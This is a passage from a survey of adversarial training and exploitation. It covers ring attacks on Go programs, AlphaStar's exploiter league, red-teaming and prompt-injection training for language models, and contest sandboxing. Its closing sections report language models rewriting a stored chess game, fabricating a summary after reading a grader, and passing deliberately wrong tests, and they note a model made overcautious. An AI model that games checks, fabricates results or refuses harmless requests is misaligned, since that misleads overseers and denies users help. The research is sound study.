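The nine adversaries used 18 times as much computing as the nine rounds of defence, so a more efficient way to find weaknesses would allow many more rounds. Samvelyan argues that searching directly for bad positions, without training an adversary, is faster than the methods used against KataGo. But an attacker can use a bad position only if the victim allows it to arise. Wang and colleagues constructed a position by hand that looks nothing like a real game, in which Black can always win by following a simple rule. When KataGo played both sides, it lost 40%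 of the games as Black.

### A different kind of network

The third defence tested the theory that convolutional networks cause the weakness. KataGo's network is mainly convolutional, which means each layer updates a point on the board using nearby points, so information crosses the board in short steps. All the other programs known to be vulnerable to the ring attack probably had convolutional networks too. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly.

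The researchers estimate that the transformer reached the level of the best human players with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. In the game it lost, Ryan Li played an opening that Wu had once had to teach KataGo using special positions. The game records on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, show that the transformer's trouble began in the first dozen moves. It had trained without those positions and seems to have developed the same weakness as KataGo.

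The transformer was also vulnerable to rings. The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% against it at 65,536 visits. Training the adversary took more than four times as much computing in total as training the transformer, mostly because the total includes the original adversary's training. The further training alone took 409 days of computing, compared with 563 for the transformer, so this attack required more computing relative to its target than the others did.

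People could also still carry out the ring attacks. Pelrine beat the transformer when it used 65,536 visits. Pelrine also copied the larger ring to beat the December 2023 version of KataGo on the third attempt, when it used 4,096 visits. Another version of the attack took more than 20 attempts even though KataGo used only 512 visits, so Wu's repairs had made some attacks much harder to copy.

### Why the programs misjudge rings

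Wu's explanation is that the network counts a ring's liberties more than once. In a straight chain of stones with six liberties, information about the liberties can travel from stone to stone until it reaches the ends. A ring has no ends, so the information may go round again, and the network could treat a ring with six liberties as if it had 12 or 18. It would then judge the ring to be very safe even when it isn't.

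The transformer made this mistake too, although convolution had seemed a plausible cause. Tseng and colleagues built a position on an 11-by-11 board in which Black was winning, but the transformer, with 512 visits, gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White fell to 1.7%. A reader who had suspected convolution later conceded in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that the theory looked wrong. A much deeper transformer might still do better. Tseng and colleagues also mention a 2024 study in which a network combining convolution and a transformer was harder to fool with ring positions than a purely convolutional one, but still vulnerable.

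The networks may also have had too few examples of rings, though this can't be the whole explanation. Rings are rare in ordinary games, and training on a small number of ring positions was enough to stop each known attack. But the version of KataGo that went through nine rounds had played many games against adversaries that made rings, and adversaries that made slightly different rings still beat it. With more ordinary self-play, the transformer became stronger but also more vulnerable to the original adversary, and so did a convolutional network that Tseng and colleagues trained for comparison.

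Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity in pairs of positions that differed only in whether a ring was complete. A few of the 256 channels in layer 26 reacted strongly, but they didn't stand out when the altered stone had no effect on the ring. Training on ring positions changed the same channels. This suggests that KataGo has a general way of judging groups that goes wrong on rings. But the network's activity began to differ in earlier layers, so the fault may start there.

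The last two explanations fit together well. If rings almost never appear in self-play, a crude rule for judging safety won't hurt the program's results there, so training creates no pressure to learn a better one. Training on a few hundred corrected positions may then add exceptions to the rule without replacing it. Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play, because an opponent that shares the program's blind spots won't exploit them. They reached this view mainly by ruling out convolution, though, and didn't test a strong Go program trained in another way, such as against a varied population of opponents.

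None of this explains the gift attack, which involves no ring. Tseng and colleagues suggest that it works only when KataGo searches enough to rate the gift highly but not enough to find what follows. That would explain why it fails at high visit counts, and why Pelrine could copy it against KataGo with one visit but not with 256.

The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. KataGo's developers began releasing larger and stronger networks that same month, and in 2026 they added support for transformers, which they describe as generally much stronger for the same amount of computing. Tseng and colleagues' own transformer was weaker than KataGo by that measure, so the design has clearly improved. The published win rates don't apply to these newer networks, and testing them properly would require adversaries trained against them.

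### Whether "superhuman" is still the right word

Writers still freely describe Go programs as superhuman. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, attributes superhuman performance to programs that combine tree search with neural networks, as AlphaGo did. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) lists Go among the games in which such programs have surpassed the best people, and cites a 2016 AlphaGo move that contradicted centuries of received wisdom. Both descriptions are accurate if "superhuman" refers to results in ordinary games.

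A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong argued that there were probably no superhuman Go programs, because strong human players could beat the best of them. This is a fair point, since a player who loses 14 of 15 games to a person isn't superhuman in that match. But Pelrine learned the method from a program that had played about a million training games. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness in the previous three years, although many enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo.

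Tseng and colleagues proposed a stricter standard. They call a program "human-robust" against a given set of opponents if there is never a moment when a person of ordinary skill could take over and reliably do much better. An all-knowing observer chooses the moment, so the person doesn't have to see the trap coming, but the person gets no hindsight. Every Go program they tested failed, because an amateur who took over at the right time would capture the stones inside the ring, or decline to give away the two stones in the gift attack.

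This standard is demanding, and a tired professional who overlooks a simple capture might fail it too, but the professional wouldn't keep making the same mistake in most games against the same opponent. The standard also separates the claim that a program usually plays better than people from the claim that it never plays much worse, which people tend to conflate when they call a program "superhuman".

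KataGo's lead over the best humans is limited even in ordinary play. In 2026, the Korean professional Shin Jin-seo beat it two games to one with a two-stone head start, apparently without using any of these attacks. Pelrine, who is not a professional, had beaten a version of KataGo despite giving it a nine-stone head start, by capturing a ring of its stones.

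## League training and other training against attackers

Self-play may be one reason strong Go programs misjudge rings of stones. An alternative is to train against many different opponents, including some trained only to find weaknesses. DeepMind trained its StarCraft II program AlphaStar this way in 2019, and researchers have since trained language models and robot software against attackers. This usually makes an agent harder to exploit, but an attacker finds only the faults that its own training equips it to find.

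### What self-play leaves out

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Suppose an agent has learned to fight well with ground units. If it starts building aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more games, so training discourages aircraft before the agent has learned to use them well. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) gives this example to explain why self-play rarely discovers new strategies. Self-play also leaves the agent vulnerable to aircraft, because it trains against copies of itself that don't build them either.

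Self-play can also cycle, because an agent that beats its latest version may have forgotten how to beat earlier ones. Vinyals and colleagues measured this in a reduced version of their training. The forgetting barely showed in ratings against a fixed set of test opponents, which were 1,519 for an agent trained only by self-play and 1,540 for an agent that also trained against its past versions. But against the past version that was hardest for it to beat, the self-play agent won only 46% of games on average, compared with 71% for the other agent.

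### Training against a mixture of past opponents

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, described a general method called policy-space response oracles. An oracle here is a procedure that finds a good response to given opponents. Each player starts with a single policy that acts at random. The method plays all the existing policies against each other, records the average payoffs in a table, and uses the table to choose a mixture, which gives each of the opponent's policies a probability. It then trains a new policy against opponents drawn from that mixture, adds it to the collection and starts again. If the opponent has policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$ with probabilities $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_K$, the new policy is approximately

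$$\pi' = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \sigma_j \, u(\pi, \pi_j),$$

where $u(\pi, \pi_j)$ is the average payoff of $\pi$ against $\pi_j$. The opponents stay fixed while the new policy trains, so this is the same one-player problem that an attacker solves against a frozen network.

The result depends on the mixture. If all the probability goes to the opponent's newest policy, the method can cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, paper replaces rock, scissors replaces paper, and rock replaces scissors. Equal probabilities give an older method called fictitious play, which approaches a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Another option is to use the equilibrium of the table. If the table contains only rock, the best response is paper. With rock and paper in the table, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, and the best response is scissors. Once all three are in the table, the equilibrium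 is to play each a third of the time, and no policy beats that on average.

In larger games, the equilibrium often assigns zero probability to some policies, so the new policy never trains in the situations that only those policies create. Lanctot and colleagues therefore guaranteed every policy a minimum share of the matches.

Lanctot and colleagues also measured how closely agents adapt to their training partners. They trained several pairs of agents in Laser Tag, changing only the random seed, and then swapped partners between the pairs. On the smallest map, agents that had trained together scored a combined 30.4 points per game, while agents from different pairs scored 20.0, a loss of 34%. On two larger maps, the losses were 63% and 72%. With a parallel version of the researchers' new method, the losses on the three maps fell to 6%, 8% and 15%. In a game about collecting apples, agents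 trained by either method lost almost nothing, presumably because they could ignore each other.

An agent trained against varied opponents can still be exploitable. In a small poker game with six cards, the new method won more against fixed opponents than a neural version of fictitious play did, but its policies were more exploitable. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that the method gives up some precision in exchange for adapting to a wider range of play. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) describes a recent variant in which language models write the policies as code.

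### Who plays whom in AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar's league followed the same scheme but gave its agents different goals. A StarCraft player chooses one of three races, each with its own units and buildings. For each race, the league trained one main agent to beat all opponents and three exploiters only to find weaknesses. DeepMind (2019) compared the exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws, even if doing so doesn't make those friends good all-round players.

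All 12 agents started as copies of networks that had learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. From time to time, the league added a frozen copy of each agent as a permanent opponent. It created almost 900 of these opponents in 44 days.

| Agent | Opponents | When the league saves a copy | Reset to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Current main agents (35%), all past players (50%), past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters (15%) | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
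| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or their earlier copies if it rarely wins | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every save |
| League exploiter | All past players | When it beats every past player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | After a save, with a 25% chance |

After a reset, an exploiter starts its search again and may find a different weakness. Its frozen copy stays in the league, so the main agents still have to defend against the old weakness.

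With hundreds of opponents, an agent that chose among them at random would waste most of its games on players it already beats. The league therefore favours hard opponents. If $p_B$ is the agent's current probability of beating opponent $B$, it meets $B$ with probability

$$\frac{(1-p_B)^k}{\sum_C (1-p_C)^k},$$

where the sum runs over all the candidates and a larger $k$ concentrates the matches on the hardest ones. Take $k = 2$ and three opponents that the agent beats with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, which add up to 0.90, so they get about 1%, 28% and 71% of the matches. An opponent that always loses gets none. If the agent later forgets how to beat that opponent, its win probability falls and the matches resume.

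This rule matters most when a single exploiter has found a weakness that no other opponent exploits. Suppose the agent beats 99 opponents 90% of the time but one exploiter only 20% of the time. If opponents were chosen uniformly at random, the exploiter would get 1% of the matches, and the agent could keep losing to it with little effect on its overall win rate. With $k = 2$, the exploiter gets $0.64/(99 \times 0.01 + 0.64)$, or about 39%.

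Very hard opponents can also waste time, because an agent that never wins learns little about how to improve. Main exploiters and struggling main agents therefore use the weight $p(1-p)$, which favours opponents of about their own level. With this weight, the three opponents in the first example would get 18%, 50% and 32% of the matches.

### How much the exploiters helped

Vinyals and colleagues tested the exploiters on one map with one race. A league of only main agents produced a main agent rated 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. They also measured how well each league's players perform as a group, which is closer to exploitability. That measure rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%.

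Recorded human games made an even larger difference. In the same simplified setting, without exploiters, agents that used no human data reached a rating of only 149. The agents that reached 1,540 started from the imitation network and received penalties for straying far from it and rewards for following strategies sampled from human games. Much of the league's variety therefore probably came from people. A later, smaller copy of the league, with one main agent and four exploiters, also started from human games. Its agents kept improving, but after five days their strategies varied very little.

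On StarCraft's official online ladder, the final agents ranked above 99.8% of active players. They played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues point out that the test didn't measure how well people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. An earlier prototype had lost a game to the professional player MaNa, but it had different training and restrictions, so that loss is weak evidence about the final league.

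In the published ladder games, some players in Grandmaster, the highest league, beat AlphaStar easily with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, an early attack with defensive towers built near the opponent's base. Vinyals and colleagues already knew about the cannon rush and mention it among the strategies of 17 agents that they kept out of training to test the league. The main agents had improved steadily against that group as a whole.

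AlphaStar's exploiters also missed weaknesses that better ones could find. An exploiter whose only goal is to win may settle for the first weakness that lets it win. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gives each exploiter a more specific goal and reports that such exploiters are much better at finding weaknesses in both the main agent and the whole league.

### Faults that exploiters cannot reach

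However good an exploiter is, it can find only the faults that its actions in the training environment can trigger. AlphaStar's exploiters could choose which units to build and where to send them, but they could not send a badly formatted message or use up the opponent's memory. A flaw in the code that receives such messages could therefore remain undetected through all 44 days of training.

Training also left out a delay that AlphaStar had on the ladder, where it took about 110 milliseconds to process what it saw and act on it. If this delay made some tactic hard to defend against, the exploiters had no chance to discover that tactic.

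Even if an exploiter crashed its opponent during training, it might get no reward. Engineers usually want training to recover from crashes rather than teach agents to cause them. AlphaStar's training games ran on processors that the data centre could reclaim at any time, so the system had to handle games that stopped partway through. A crash in one player's software could easily have looked like another interruption.

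To find these faults, developers would have to run exploiters against the finished program, with its real input code and time limits, and count a forfeit as a win. The exploiters would also need a wider choice of actions, including ones that an ordinary opponent would never try.

### Searching for bad positions instead of opponents

An exploiter has to play its way into a position where its opponent makes mistakes. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) describes a search that starts directly from such positions. Samvelyan used it to map the weaknesses of TiZero, a football agent that had trained for 45 days through self-play and a hand-designed series of lessons.

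The search compares TiZero with 51 reference policies: 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple programs that come with the game. Let $V(\pi_A, \pi_B)$ be 1 if team A scores first from a given position, −1 if team B does, and 0 if nobody scores within 128 time steps. For a reference policy $\pi_R$ and TiZero's policy $\pi_T$, the search looks for positions with a high value of

$$V(\pi_R, \pi_T) - V(\pi_T, \pi_T).$$

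The value is 1 if the reference policy scores against TiZero from a position where TiZero can't score against itself. The search starts with random positions, repeatedly shifts the players and the ball slightly, and keeps the changes that raise this value.

In random positions, TiZero did slightly better than the reference policies on average. But in about 90% of the positions the search found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero. In roughly 70% of cases, the reference policies scored within 128 steps, which is only about 4% of a full match.

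TiZero made some basic mistakes, such as passing to teammates who were clearly offside and sometimes shooting into its own goal. It also sprinted all the time and tried to block opponents instead of taking the ball, so a player who moved slowly could walk past three defenders and score. This last weakness is probably the most useful to an opponent, because anyone can choose to move slowly.

The 90% is also likely to be somewhat too high, because Samvelyan and colleagues estimated each value from only four repetitions of a game with random outcomes, and a search that keeps the highest estimates will keep some that are high by chance. They left retraining TiZero on these positions to future work, so the study doesn't show whether retraining would make it harder to beat.

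### Language models that attack and defend

Language-model developers have often alternated between attack and repair, as researchers did with KataGo. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, a method that makes this process continuous. A single model rewrites a harmful or harmless request as the attacker, then answers the rewritten request as the defender. A second model judges the answer. The defender scores for avoiding harmful answers and for helping with harmless requests, without which it could win by refusing everything. The attacker scores when the defender fails.

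Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe answer to every prompt. Suppose the judge's score is negative for an unsafe answer and zero for a plain refusal. A defender that always refused would score zero, so at equilibrium the defender must average at least zero. The attacker is already using the prompts that lower the defender's score most, so no other prompt can push the score below zero. The proof doesn't cover a model that hasn't reached equilibrium, and "safe" means only that the judge rates the answer safe.

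When Liu and colleagues trained only the attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks used the same tactic. When both sides trained together, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks. Models trained with Self-RedTeam also resisted attacks better in most tests. But an attacker that could plan over several turns of conversation still succeeded on 62 to 80% of harmful requests, down from 76 to 88% before the training. The training games had only one turn, which may explain why the improvement was small.

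Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that the attacker and defender shouldn't share a model or have exactly opposite goals. If any failure by the defender counts as a win for the attacker, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, and neither learns much from that. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker instead tries to make the defender confuse harmful and harmless requests, so that it helps with a harmful one or refuses a harmless one.

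The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded in three collections of known attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Do Anything Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| AdvGame with an attacker that doesn't improve | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
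| AdvGame with a judge that scores one answer at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| AdvGame without averaging over recent versions | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

In AdvGame, an attacker that keeps improving clearly helps, but less than the other two parts of the method. One is a judge that compares two answers and picks the better one. The other is generating the training examples with models that are running averages of recent versions. Removing either did more harm than freezing the attacker, so not all of AdvGame's advantage over Self-RedTeam can be credited to the contest between attacker and defender.

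The protection also has gaps. AdvGame trains against attacks written in readable language. When an automated method attacked Qwen with unreadable text, 25.3% of attacks succeeded against the AdvGame version, compared with 23.4% against the Self-RedTeam version. AdvGame also made a version of Meta's Llama model overcautious. It complied with 69.9% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, down from 98.8%.

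OpenAI has used the same idea on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* describes an attacker that started from GPT-5.5 and trained with about as much computing as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of its main models. Its main task was prompt injection, which means getting a model to obey text in its input that neither its user nor its operator wrote. In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI then used many defenders with different strengths, which rewarded the attacker for finding each one's weaknesses. In a test with nine frozen defenders, an attack that worked on one often failed on others.

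OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red later attacked that model in scenarios from a public competition, less than 4% of its attempts succeeded. This is a strong result, since GPT-Red could test and revise its attacks on the model. But GPT-Red had trained against models only up to GPT-5.5. The repaired versions of KataGo faced a harder test, because the adversaries that beat each version had trained against it. On types of attack and task that OpenAI had kept out of GPT-5.6's training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.

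GPT-Red's reward also limits which attacks it can find. The attacker may change only certain parts of the defender's input, such as one web page or one tool's output, and an attack that breaks the rules earns nothing. These restrictions keep the training realistic and prevent cheating, but they also mean GPT-Red won't discover attacks on the software around the model. Even within its rules, GPT-Red had less practice with images and conversations of several turns.

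### Coding agents that rewrite their attacks

An attacker that writes programs can reach faults that an exploiter choosing game moves can't. The October 2026 robot study, *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, used coding agents, language models that write, run and revise software, as attackers and defenders. In each of eight generations, five attackers and one defender wrote programs for a simulated robot. The programs then ran without further changes, and a referee used the simulator's records to decide the result. Before the next generation, the agents received the results and their opponents' code. The agents' programs and notes changed during the study, but the language models stayed the same.

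Besides the walking humanoid, the study included a self-driving car on an empty 60-metre route. The defender won if the car arrived, the attacker won if it crashed or left the road, and running out of time was a draw. In the second generation, all five matches were draws. The defender found that several attacks had the same effect on the car's controls, and wrote a recovery program that took over when that effect occurred. In the third generation, the car arrived in all five matches.

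The attackers then targeted the recovery program itself. It was designed to switch off under a certain condition, and in the fourth generation an attacker deliberately created that condition, which led to a collision. In the next two generations, attackers interfered with the program's sensor inputs and competed with its commands. The defender added more checks, and the attackers looked for interference that would pass them. Over all 40 matches, the car arrived 18 times, ran out of time 16 times and crashed 6 times.

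The humanoid results suggest that a defence can make some attacks work. Of the 40 attacks, 30 stopped an undefended robot, and a defended robot reached its goal in only 11 of 90 attempts against them. The other ten attacks failed to stop the undefended robot, but the defended robot reached its goal in only 14 of 30 attempts against them. The defence caused no failures in the eight runs without an attack, so some of these ten attacks may have worked by triggering the defence. The difference could also be due to chance, because each attack was tried only once against the undefended robot. The study counted an attack only if it also worked without the defence, so attacks that exploited a fault in the defence alone were not counted.

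The study ran the whole process only once on each platform, with one simple task, so another run might have produced quite different attacks and a more successful defender. It also didn't test agents that couldn't read each other's code. The attackers may have turned to attacking the defence because they could see exactly how it worked.

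## Competition sandboxes and language models inside them

The attackers in the robot study could read the defender's code because they were given it as part of the experiment. In a contest, the organiser decides what each entry can read or change. That decision matters more now that language models compete, because many of them work through a command line and can do anything it allows.

### What an organiser has to separate

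Anything two programs share can become a route for an attack. Programs that run in one process can replace each other's functions, as MeasureBot did in the Darwin Game, and programs that can reach the same files can read or damage each other's code. Random numbers need protection too, since an entry in the 1999 rock-paper-scissors contest beat the random player by predicting its numbers. An organiser can choose the random number generator's seed after entries close and publish it after the match, so that others can reproduce the match but no entry can predict the numbers.

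Battlecode is a contest run by MIT students in which teams program armies of virtual robots. Under its early rules, each robot ran in its own virtual machine, an isolated environment for running code, and even robots on the same team could communicate only by broadcasting messages within the game. Under the 2012 rules, a match was the best of three games, and a program could carry information from one game to the next only through a small "team memory".

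These sandboxes have failed at least once. MIT EECS's *Robot armies duke it out in Battlecode's epic on-screen battles* describes a student who found a way out of the software space meant for contestants and reported it before the tournament.

The match record needs the most protection, because a player that can rewrite it doesn't need to play well. Organizers usually keep the game in software that the players can't reach. In a Kaggle contest by ARC Prize (2026), the game engine runs behind a gateway, and entrants can install the same engine on their own computers. This lets them test against the exact rules, but changing their copy doesn't affect the one that produces the scores. That contest has no opponents, but the same arrangement works for matches between programs. *ProxyWar* (Peng, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes tournaments between programs written by language models. The framework stores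 the game state and enforces the rules, while the programs receive observations and return actions. The programs must also pass a set of tests before they play, which prevents many crashes.

### Counting instructions instead of seconds

A time limit in seconds is hard to enforce fairly because a program's speed depends on what else the computer is doing. *General Rules*, from a contest in which two bots share a computer and each has 100 milliseconds per game cycle, requires a bot to stop all background work when its time is up. A bot that kept using half the processor would leave its rival with only about 50 milliseconds' worth of computing. Bots that break this rule or consistently exceed the time limit face disqualification, and the organisers decide what counts as "consistently".

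Battlecode counts instructions instead. Its contestants have mostly written in Java, which a compiler turns into simple instructions called bytecodes, such as subtracting one number from another. The 2024 rules give each robot a fixed number of bytecodes per turn. According to cory.li's *Java bytecode hacking for fun and profit*, the aim is to cap total computation and guarantee each team an equal amount. A busy computer slows the match, but every robot still gets its full allowance.

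Reaching the limit doesn't forfeit the match either. In the early rules, a turn could end after any bytecode, even halfway through a calculation, and the program resumed from that point in the next round. A slow program therefore reacted late, and an endless loop left one robot idle while the rest of its team kept playing.

The drawback is that writing economical code becomes part of the game. In a 2013 lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, a member of the previous year's winning team explained that a loop that counts down to zero uses two fewer bytecodes per pass than one that counts up. Looping over 100 objects this way saves 200 bytecodes, enough for two more calls to the functions that let a robot sense its surroundings. Under the 2013 rules, also on MIT OpenCourseWare, a robot normally consumed 2 units of power per turn, but only 1 if it used no bytecodes.

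An instruction count also doesn't measure all the resources a program uses, since a few instructions can allocate a lot of memory. Battlecode's 2026 rules have separate sections on bytecode costs, memory use and execution time.

### Loss, void or replay

Some programs will crash or run out of time whatever the organiser does, and the scoring rule for those matches can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose an agent wins half its matches, loses the rest, and can tell shortly before the end of a match whether it will lose. The table shows how often it would win under three scoring rules if it used either of two tricks.

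| What happens after a crash | Agent crashes every opponent at the start | Agent crashes itself whenever it is about to lose |
|---|---|---|
| The program that crashed loses | Wins 100% | Wins 50% |
| The match is void and doesn't count | No match counts | Wins 100% of the matches that count |
| One replay, in which a crash is a loss | Wins 100% | Wins 75% |

Scoring a crash as a loss rewards attacks, as it did when the tic-tac-toe player made its rivals run out of memory. Voiding the match removes that reward but creates an easier trick, because any program can crash itself, whereas crashing an opponent requires finding a fault in it. A replay gives a losing agent another chance. If it normally wins with probability $p$ and the rules allow $k$ replays, it can raise its chance of winning to

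$$1-(1-p)^{k+1},$$

which is about 94% for an agent that normally wins half the time and gets three replays.

Scoring a crash as a loss therefore seems the least bad of the three rules, provided the organiser also looks for programs that cause crashes. The organiser could also penalise the program that crashed without rewarding its opponent, as Alex Mennen's prisoner's dilemma tournament did, though that didn't fully remove the incentive to attack.

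In a post titled *Issue*, a participant in a contest for game-playing agents complained that after a time-out, the game resumed where it had stopped, but the agent restarted with no memory of what it had done. This puts agents that plan over many moves at a disadvantage. In a two-player contest, it would also reward players for making their opponents time out.

Recording why a program stopped is helpful. The rules of a programming course at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) give different error codes to programs that run out of time, run out of memory or tamper with the sandbox. But these codes don't identify who caused the failure. A program that runs out of memory because of a bug gets the same code whether or not its opponent triggered the bug with a strange but legal move.

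### Thirty entries that recognised each other

Separating programs completely doesn't stop them from cooperating, because they still have to exchange moves. Murdoch and Zieliński (2004) explain in *Covert Channels for Collusion in Online Computer Games* how their research group won a 2002 Connect Four contest at the University of Cambridge this way. In Connect Four, players take turns dropping counters into a seven-column grid and try to get four in a row. The organisers let players pass so that entrants couldn't use the standard strategies. This also meant that nobody could force a win against perfect play.

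Murdoch and Zieliński found a simple strategy that never lost but rarely won. The contest began with a league that awarded two points for winning a match and one for a draw, so a program that always drew would finish behind any program that could beat the weaker entries. So they supplied weak entries of their own. Each person could submit ten programs, and three people from the group submitted 30 of the 43 entries.

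Two of the 30, the "Foxes", were meant to win the contest. Four "Roosters" lost to the Foxes on purpose, and 24 "Chickens" lost to both the Foxes and the Roosters. They all played for a draw against everyone else. The group needed the Roosters because it wanted to fill all five places in the knockout stage, which went to the top five programs in the league.

When several moves were equally good, the programs chose among them in a pattern that only the group knew, which let them recognise each other. After ten moves, a Chicken that recognised a Fox passed until it lost. Murdoch and Zieliński estimated that an unrelated program making effectively random choices would match the pattern in at most about one game in 960.

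The group's programs took the first six places. Each Fox won 58 matches, drew 26 and lost none, for 142 points, while the best independent program scored 99. Since the 28 Roosters and Chickens each lost to each Fox twice, 56 of each Fox's 58 wins must have come against them. If those matches had been draws, the Foxes would have scored 86 points each and finished behind all seven independent programs that searched ahead.

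This exploited the league's scoring rather than how the rival programs worked, so it was not an implementation attack. The organisers had banned outside communication and passed on only the moves, but the rules didn't explicitly forbid collusion, and no sandbox could have blocked a signal made of legal moves.

Murdoch and Zieliński considered changing the scoring instead. They recalculated the league by repeatedly removing the lowest-scoring programs and the points others had won from them. This eliminated the Chickens but left the two Foxes tied with the seven best independent programs, with no obvious way to choose a winner. An expert could also look for entries that seem exceptionally unlucky, although colluders who expected this check could lose less conspicuously. A lower limit on entries per person would have helped in this case, because a Fox gained only one extra point for each match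 a colluder threw.

### Language models that altered the stored game

In the best-known case of a language model cheating at a game, the player was poorly separated from the match record. In early 2025, Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, told several models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any person. The models could run commands on the computer that stored the game.

According to the summary in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 edited the stored position or other files instead of losing in a substantial share of trials. These are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried this only after a hint that normal play wouldn't succeed.

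The models exploited a fault in the harness, not in Stockfish. The harness let a player change the position, so the same edit would have worked against any other engine. The case is therefore more like the program that deleted the files containing the correct answers than like the attacks on KataGo. Storing the position where the player couldn't write to it would have prevented the edits, but wouldn't have changed what the models tried to do.

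It is less clear how far the chess study's results apply to models in general. A model given a command line and an almost impossible task could treat the whole computer as part of the puzzle, and an instruction to win doesn't specify which methods are acceptable. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) criticises the chess study for using a single toy setting. The paper tests models in eight settings, five of which don't involve coding, and counts a behaviour as specification gaming if it scores well but isn't what the developers or users intended.

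In one setting, the model had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the grading program, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary. In another, the model had to write code that passed a set of tests, including one that expected a wrong answer. The model could decline to submit, so the researchers counted code that passed every test as gaming.

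Every leading model in the test gamed the task at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the two Claude models least often. Letting a model give up, or telling it not to exploit a particular feature, reduced the behaviour substantially but didn't eliminate it.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of models before and after reasoning training. The training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%, which fits the difference Palisade found between its two groups of models. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase may come from greater ability, since some of the models without reasoning training couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat.

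Some of the settings are also open to other interpretations. In one, the model learns that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. A model that picks that answer may be doing what it thinks the user wants. The study is good evidence that models exploit scoring, but it doesn't test whether they attack other agents, because none of the eight settings includes a rival program.

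### Models that write the competing programs

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *CodeClash*, did give the models rivals. Each model writes a program, the programs play each other, and the models then revise them for the next round. Eight models competed in six games, or arenas: Core War, poker, a snake game, a tank battle, a battle between teams of robots, and Halite, a game about capturing territory. Every pair of models played ten tournaments of 15 rounds in each arena, for a total of

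$$\binom{8}{2} \times 6 \times 10 \times 15 = 25{,}200 \text{ rounds}.$$

Each model revises its program in its own container, an isolated environment with its own files, and can issue up to 30 commands per round. It keeps nothing from earlier rounds except what it has written in its files. The harness then copies both programs into another container, where they usually play 1,000 games, and the program that wins more games wins the round. Afterwards, each model gets a copy of the game logs. Some models edited their copies, but this couldn't change the result because the harness had already determined it.

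Before each round, the harness checks whether each program is valid. If only one is, it wins the round, and if neither is, the round is a tie. A model therefore can't gain by breaking its own program, and it can't break its rival's because it can't reach the rival's files. The programs are less separated during the match, when both run in the same container, and Yang and colleagues don't describe any further barrier between them.

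They also checked whether player order mattered by having identical programs play each other for 25 rounds. One position had an advantage in a Battlecode game that they tried but didn't use in the main experiment. Randomizing the order brought the win rate back to 50%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best overall, winning 69.9% of its tournaments. But the models were poor at responding to an opponent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of all its rounds, but less than a third of those that followed a loss. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 judge the models' work, and its judgements mostly agreed with those of human reviewers. For every model except the two Claude models, more than 65% of rounds included changes that neither the logs nor the model's own tests supported. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsupported explanations for its defeats in 17% of rounds on average, and in 46% of rounds in the snake game.

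Yang and colleagues report attempts to counter the opponent's strategy, but no attacks on the opponent's software or the harness beyond what Core War allows. But they didn't look for such attacks. GPT-5 judged whether the models had good reasons for their changes and had tested them, so a deliberate attempt to crash a rival could have gone unnoticed.

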